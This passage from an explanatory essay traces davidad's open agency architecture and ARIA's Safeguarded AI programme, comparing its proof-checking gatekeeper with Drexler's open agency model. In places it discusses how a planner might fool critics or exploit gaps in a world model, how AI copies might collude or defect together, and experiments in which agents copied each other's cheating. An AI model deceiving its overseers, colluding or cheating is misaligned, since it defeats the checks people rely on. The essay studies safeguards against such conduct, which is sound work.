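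davidad quoted the objection under his own post and accepted much of it. The planning stage of OAA would contain that powerful part, he wrote, and formal specifications and model checking would keep it pointed at the right objective. He also didn't mind the charge of going around the central problem, if that problem is to build a system to which humanity could happily defer forever. Humanity would need something more ambitious in the long run. He offered OAA as a compromise because he thought time was short and the theory was not ready.

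Drexler replied in the same thread, apparently believing that a chatbot had written the objection in Soares's style (davidad had also posted a chatbot-written objection in that style). He said the objection confused the services model with his argument about collusion, which places no limit on how intelligent the systems are.

Drexler and davidad both accept that one component may be extremely intelligent, but they rely on different safeguards. Drexler's reply works best against a planner that needs other systems' help to fool the critics, and is weaker against one that can fool them alone. Davidad's proof requirement would catch a planner of the second kind, as long as the world model and the specification cover the harm it intends.

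Soares's summary of OAA focuses its criticism on that condition. He noted that anything capable of finding the policy also pushes against the theorem. A planner that searches hard enough for high scores will tend to find places where the formal model differs from the world, even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone. He still thought such a theorem would be valuable to aim at, perhaps even if it couldn't withstand a superintelligent adversary.

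Another commenter thought the danger might come earlier, while AI systems are gaining the understanding that goes into the world model. davidad answered that the modelling stage would mostly organise existing science, and that the inventive work and most of the power to change the world would be in engineering, which belongs to the planning stage.

### Good enough maps

A more basic objection is that nobody can build an adequate world model or prove much about it. davidad used to make a version of this argument against the computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposals for provably beneficial AI, saying that no proof about a model can guarantee anything about the world because the two are not the same. By 2022 he agreed with Russell that people could plausibly make good enough models, though he thought this probably required credal sets.

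Davidad's case rests partly on how much the model can leave out. It doesn't have to cover anything below the level of quantum chemistry, since a policy that has passed the checks would avoid the risks of exotic physics. If scientists disagree about a theory, the set can include both versions. Uncertainty makes the set larger and the surviving policies more conservative, but doesn't by itself make the guarantee false. He expected AI systems to write most of the model. He called it one of humanity's largest scientific projects, but thought it would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider.

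One reviewer of Kolly and Segerie's post, who had earlier discussed the plan with davidad, found the comparison with the collider very implausible. The reviewer asked how OAA would handle a factory in which AI systems design and build robots, which seemed about the least that people would want from such powerful technology. A proof of safety would have to cover the machines, their software and everything they might go on to make. Household robots raise the same difficulty, as does any program that an AI system writes for people to run. AI systems' much greater skill at machine-checked proof since 2026 partly answers this objection, but a proof still can't supply facts that the model lacks.

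The reviewer also doubted that governments and companies would accept the sacrifices the plan required. Kolly and Segerie had estimated that the major AI companies would need to stop building larger models for at least a year. davidad's roadmap called for a formal commitment from those companies by 2028 and an international consortium by 2029.

Small prototypes could have settled some of this. The 2023 explanation proposed several, including a "toy infra-Bayesian Super Mario", a simple video game in which researchers could try out planning with credal sets. A co-author reviewed the post about two years later and was still excited by the plan, but called the complete lack of prototypes the main reason for not recommending this kind of approach to policymakers. Somebody should have built the game by then or, if it was hard to build, made that known. A commenter who had studied infra-Bayesianism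 under Kosoy for half a year replied that neither of them could work out what an infra-Bayesian Super Mario was supposed to be.

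## The Safeguarded AI programme and what remained of the idea, 2024 to 2026

Davidad got the chance to build parts of his architecture at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK public body that funds ambitious research. As a programme director there, he launched Safeguarded AI. The programme has £59 million in funding, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, and runs until the end of 2027. He published its first thesis, the document that explains a programme's aims, in February 2024.

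A month later davidad added a note to his 2022 post. He wrote that the thesis had largely overtaken the post and that he no longer used "OAA" as a proper noun, but that he still considered Safeguarded AI an open agency architecture.

### The gatekeeper

The first thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), proposes a "gatekeeper", a workflow that lets an AI system act only after a computer has checked a proof that the risk is low enough. Developers normally test a model on a finite list of questions, or ask skilled users to provoke it into bad behaviour. Either method can find a problem, but a clean result is weak evidence about prompts that nobody tried. Users can also build a model into larger programs that call it repeatedly, which creates far more situations than testers can cover.

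The workflow starts with a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models available. Engineers copy it and train the copies for different jobs:

1. Some copies help experts write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, using scientific papers, data and conversation. Another helps stakeholders discuss risks and benefits, and turns their conclusions into a specification.
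2. People review every proposed change to the world model or the specification.
3. Further training turns one copy into an autonomous system that does the job and is easy to verify.
4. Another copy searches for a proof that this system meets the specification, and writes a proof certificate.
5. A simple checker, which is itself formally verified, accepts or rejects the certificate.
6. Stakeholders decide whether to deploy the system.

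The copies that write the world model have roughly human-level ability, so people have a fair chance of following their work. The proof searcher and the final system can be far more capable than humans because, as in OAA, the checker doesn't rely on their honesty. But the modelling copies could all leave out the same danger, and the human reviewers would then have to notice the omission.

The thesis seeks this guarantee for the finished system:

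P(unsafe trajectory | c) ≤ p for every c in I.

A trajectory is a whole course of events, c is one set of starting conditions, and I is the set of all starting conditions that people consider plausible, which may be infinite. The guarantee is that the probability of an unsafe trajectory is at most p for every plausible set of starting conditions. Suppose p is 0.1% for a system that balances an electricity grid. A 2% risk on evenings when a major cable is already down would break the guarantee, even if such evenings are so rare that the average risk, which is closer to what ordinary testing measures, is far below 0.1%.

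People also have to define "unsafe". In one of the thesis's examples, the AI controller must have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of harming someone who would have been fine if it had done nothing. This counts only the harm the controller adds, so a controller that ignored a preventable accident would pass. People would need a separate requirement for how well it does its job.

The proof can also cover a system that checks itself as it runs. Before each action, a verifier checks whether a simple backup controller could still return everything to a safe state afterwards. If the verifier can't confirm this in time, the backup takes over.

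### Where people decide

The gatekeeper workflow and Drexler's model put human decisions in different places.

| Decision | Drexler's open agency model | Gatekeeper workflow of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| What to aim for | People write a goal and can rewrite it after seeing the plans | Stakeholders agree on the benefits they want and the risks they accept |
| Which description of the world to trust | No separate decision | People review every change to the world model |
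| Which plan to use | People choose among several plans, with advice from critics | Training produces a system, and the checker accepts or rejects the proof |
| Whether to start | Choosing a plan starts the work | Stakeholders make a go/no-go decision after seeing the guarantee |
| Whether to change course | People revise the plan using reports from monitors | Software looks for signs that the world model is wrong, and a backup controller can take over |

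As in OAA, people make most of their decisions before the work begins. The go/no-go decision is broader than anything in Drexler's model because it covers whether to publish or release the machine-learning methods. Davidad worried that these methods, while making AI less prone to accidents, would also make it easier to misuse.

### A bet that rivals would cooperate

Davidad hoped the programme would lead to a worldwide scientific consensus that AI behind gatekeepers could protect humanity from rogue AI within 15 years, while providing more than 5% of the economic value of unconstrained AI in the meantime. Competing companies and governments would then have a reason to commit to this route together.

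An appendix to Dalrymple's thesis models the choice as a game between two players. In one case, the safe route takes ten years and yields about 17% of the usual economic value during that time, while mainstream AI has a 50% chance of ending in disaster. The table gives one player's expected payoff, on a scale where disaster is worth 0 and winning the race without disaster is worth 1.

| | Rival uses gatekeepers | Rival builds mainstream AI |
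|---|---|---|
| Player uses gatekeepers | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Player builds mainstream AI | 0.51 | 0.28 |

Each player does best by matching the other. An agreement can therefore hold once both sides trust it, but a player who expects the rival to race should race too.

The result depends heavily on the 50% figure, which davidad chose as the least confident assumption rather than estimating it from evidence. If the chance of disaster is below about a third and the other figures stay the same, racing is the better choice even against a rival who cooperates, and the agreement collapses.

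### The programme changes course

ARIA had planned to give £18 million, nearly a third of the budget, to a single non-profit that would develop the machine learning for the gatekeeper. Its funding page for *Safeguarded AI* says ARIA first paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals. In November 2025, shortly before the final applications were due, ARIA stopped the competition.

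Davidad gave his reasons in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so he thought ordinary models would soon be able to do much of what the specialist team was meant to build. He told colleagues that he would probably choose no team, and ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't just stop. The £18 million went to the programme's software tools instead.

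ARIA later cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the main application, though existing projects continued. The team on one of these, a study of pharmaceutical supply chains, has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry. ARIA explained that the programme was meant to demonstrate a much safer way of deploying AI than general chat access. The plan was based on the idea that developers might not make high-risk models openly available, an assumption that had proved false.

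In spring 2026, after almost three years, davidad handed the programme to Nora Ammann, who had worked on it from the start. He stayed on as a technical adviser. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) presents such handovers as deliberate policy, since the agency's directors typically serve for three years.

Ammann set out the new plan in *Safeguarded AI*, the second thesis, in May 2026. She judged that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper had become less likely, and chose instead to make society more resilient to AI risks. The programme is now building open-source tools that let large groups of AI agents produce software, designs and scientific models that come with proofs.

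Cybersecurity comes first because the need is urgent and formal verification has already worked there. In HACMS, an earlier programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, formally verified software on real systems, including a crewed helicopter, withstood sustained attack by expert testers. But the work of verification grew too fast as programs got larger, and Ammann expects AI to change that. Davidad's favourite test case was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

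Several open-agency features survive in the second thesis. Capable AI systems that nobody has to trust still do the searching, and a small trusted program still does the checking. People steer the agents and audit the specifications, and stakeholders deliberate over acceptable risks. Monitors still compare events with the world model. Ammann notes that as AI does more of the proving, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, so people most need to examine those.

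However, the second thesis has no go/no-go decision for each deployment. Ammann also wants AI to work in areas where people must now approve every step, which is a further move away from Drexler's practice of consulting people during the work. But the programme has moved closer to Drexler by aiming at bounded products such as a firewall, whereas OAA in 2022 was meant to produce one powerful policy that would build infrastructure across the planet.

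### The citation record

Dalrymple's thesis lists 58 references, and Ammann's recommends 17 works for further reading. None of these are by Drexler, so someone who read only the lists might conclude that his work had no influence on the programme.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, May 2024) gave a common definition to several similar research plans. Under this definition, a guaranteed safe AI system needs a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that provides a quantitative guarantee. The paper's 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had discovered at the UK's Bletchley summit on AI safety how much their ideas overlapped with davidad's.

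In the acknowledgements, davidad thanks Drexler for formulating the open agency model and cites the 2023 essay. He says the model had already described safe AI as interacting parts, with "separation of concerns between specification, problem-solving, and solution-checking". This acknowledgement is much more specific than the "many high-level ideas" that Kolly and Segerie had mentioned. It also describes Drexler's model in davidad's terms. In Drexler's model, users state their goals in ordinary language and critics give opinions about plans, and neither step requires a formal specification or a proof.

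The theses don't cite Drexler, so davidad and Ammann didn't use his work to support their case there, but davidad may still have learned from it. Most of the references concern technical matters such as proof formats and modelling languages, which Drexler's essays don't cover. The first thesis doesn't cite davidad's own posts on OAA either, and that doesn't mean they had no influence on it.

The separation of parts is also older than both men's proposals, although Drexler's influence on davidad is well documented. Dalrymple and colleagues say that the first system with separate components for modelling, specification and verification was arguably a problem-solving program that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described in 1961.

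### What davidad thinks now

In *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, davidad compares unsafe AI to uranium, which engineers put inside a containment vessel so that they can use it. The AI works in a sealed environment and produces a piece of software, perhaps with small neural networks that each do one thing. The software leaves that environment only if it has a checked proof.

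When the host praised the idea of safety through narrowness and began to name Drexler's 2019 report, davidad finished the title but didn't discuss the report. Instead he said that his own work from 2022 to 2025 had assumed researchers would develop a safe method of using AI, and that international coordination would then make everyone with enough computing power follow it or an equivalent. "I don't think that's feasible anymore," he said.

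He meant that it was politically infeasible, and he still thinks the method could work technically. His first reason was China's effort to make its own advanced chips. Reuters had reported in late 2025 that China was running a huge project to end its dependence on ASML, the Dutch company whose machines make the most advanced chips. He argued that even if the project fails, China's leaders have enough reason to expect success that they won't agree to slow down. His second reason was that governments and companies don't share a belief that the risk is very high, and he thinks the risk has been falling since about 2024. The game in his first thesis leads to the same conclusion, since cooperation breaks down when the chance of disaster is low enough.

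Davidad acknowledges that a serious warning could change this. He also thinks the United States and China could still agree to restrict the most capable models to vetted organisations, because both could keep competing under such a rule.

If the world did have time, davidad would give a contained superintelligence only problems that have a single right answer. People might ask for a face mask with a certain cost, weight and efficiency, then add about 50 tiebreakers, such as the smoothest possible shape, until only one design is best. The AI would have to prove that it had found that design, which would leave it no freedom to hide a message in the design or steer people towards an outcome it preferred. He estimates that tasks like this account for 5% to 12% of GDP.

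This is a stricter limit than Drexler's bounded tasks, and almost the reverse of his approach to planning. Drexler wants several plans because people exercise control by choosing among them, whereas davidad wants people to make every choice in advance, leaving none to the machine.

He no longer expects this to be ready in time to prevent dangerous superintelligence. In 2022 he predicted that OAA would take five to ten years, which he now considers too slow. He expects some AI systems to go rogue and many others to be aligned, and hopes the aligned ones will use the programme's tools to prove things to each other and defend against the rest. His confidence in the aligned systems comes partly from experiments by others, but he gives more weight to his "non empirical vibes" from talking to successive models.

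This hope raises the question of collusion again. Davidad imagines 20 AI systems working together, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of defecting on a given day, and says that a majority would never defect. If they act independently, the chance of a majority defecting on the same day is less than 1 in 10²⁷. If they are so alike that they all defect together, the chance is 1 in 1,000 each day, or about 31% over a year.

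When the host raised this problem, davidad answered that giving the systems different standing instructions would probably be enough, though different underlying models would help too. Drexler was more cautious, advising people to treat copies of one model as a single source of information. Vaid's experiments, in which agents running on one model readily copied each other's cheating, also suggest that davidad is too relaxed about this.

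### Proofs about groups and proofs about grids

Machine-checked proof has advanced faster than almost anyone expected when davidad proposed OAA. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company produced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians had written the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. In 24 days, Axiom's staff and dozens of AI agents turned it into 43.1 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

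The agents found 34 noteworthy problems in the published record and many small errors. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues explain in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the agents needed a different proof from the published one for one theorem. Nine days later the company released *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, which formalizes a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry.

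These results strongly support one part of davidad's plan. AI systems can write proofs far too long for any person to read, and a small program can check them. The agents had a human proof to follow, which they wouldn't have for a new controller on a power grid, but the length of a proof is no longer a good reason to think the plan impossible.

We can learn much less about the world model from these results. A finite group is anything that fits the definition, so once Lean accepts a proof, mathematicians only have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. A grid model also has to match real cables, weather and people. If the model has a transformer failing once in 50 years when it really fails once in five, Lean will still accept a valid proof based on the wrong figure, and the real grid will be more dangerous than the proof implies. Axiom's agents found mistakes because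 some step in an argument didn't follow, but a wrong failure rate doesn't invalidate any step, so somebody has to find it by measurement.

The host put a similar worry to davidad, that a world model only moves the uncertainty elsewhere. Davidad replied that the best scientific theories are simple, and that people have tested them far beyond the scales that matter for infrastructure. He said that with help from AI, thousands of scientists could check the assumptions even if nobody could follow the proof. The model would only have to support limits, such as a chance below 1% of three hurricanes at once, rather than predict the weather years ahead. A proof would then show that a disaster is unlikely "if science is true".

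This is a good answer for the laws of physics, but a weaker one for the condition of old equipment or the behaviour of customers and attackers, which no simple theory describes. Cybersecurity avoids some of the difficulty because a program's code describes exactly what the program does, so nobody has to estimate its behaviour from measurements. People still have to specify what the program should do, and a proof about code assumes that the hardware works as intended.

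Davidad said that, for physical systems, the programme had so far mostly funded theory and there was nothing yet for people to try. He expects the first useful tools at the end of 2027, when the programme is due to finish.
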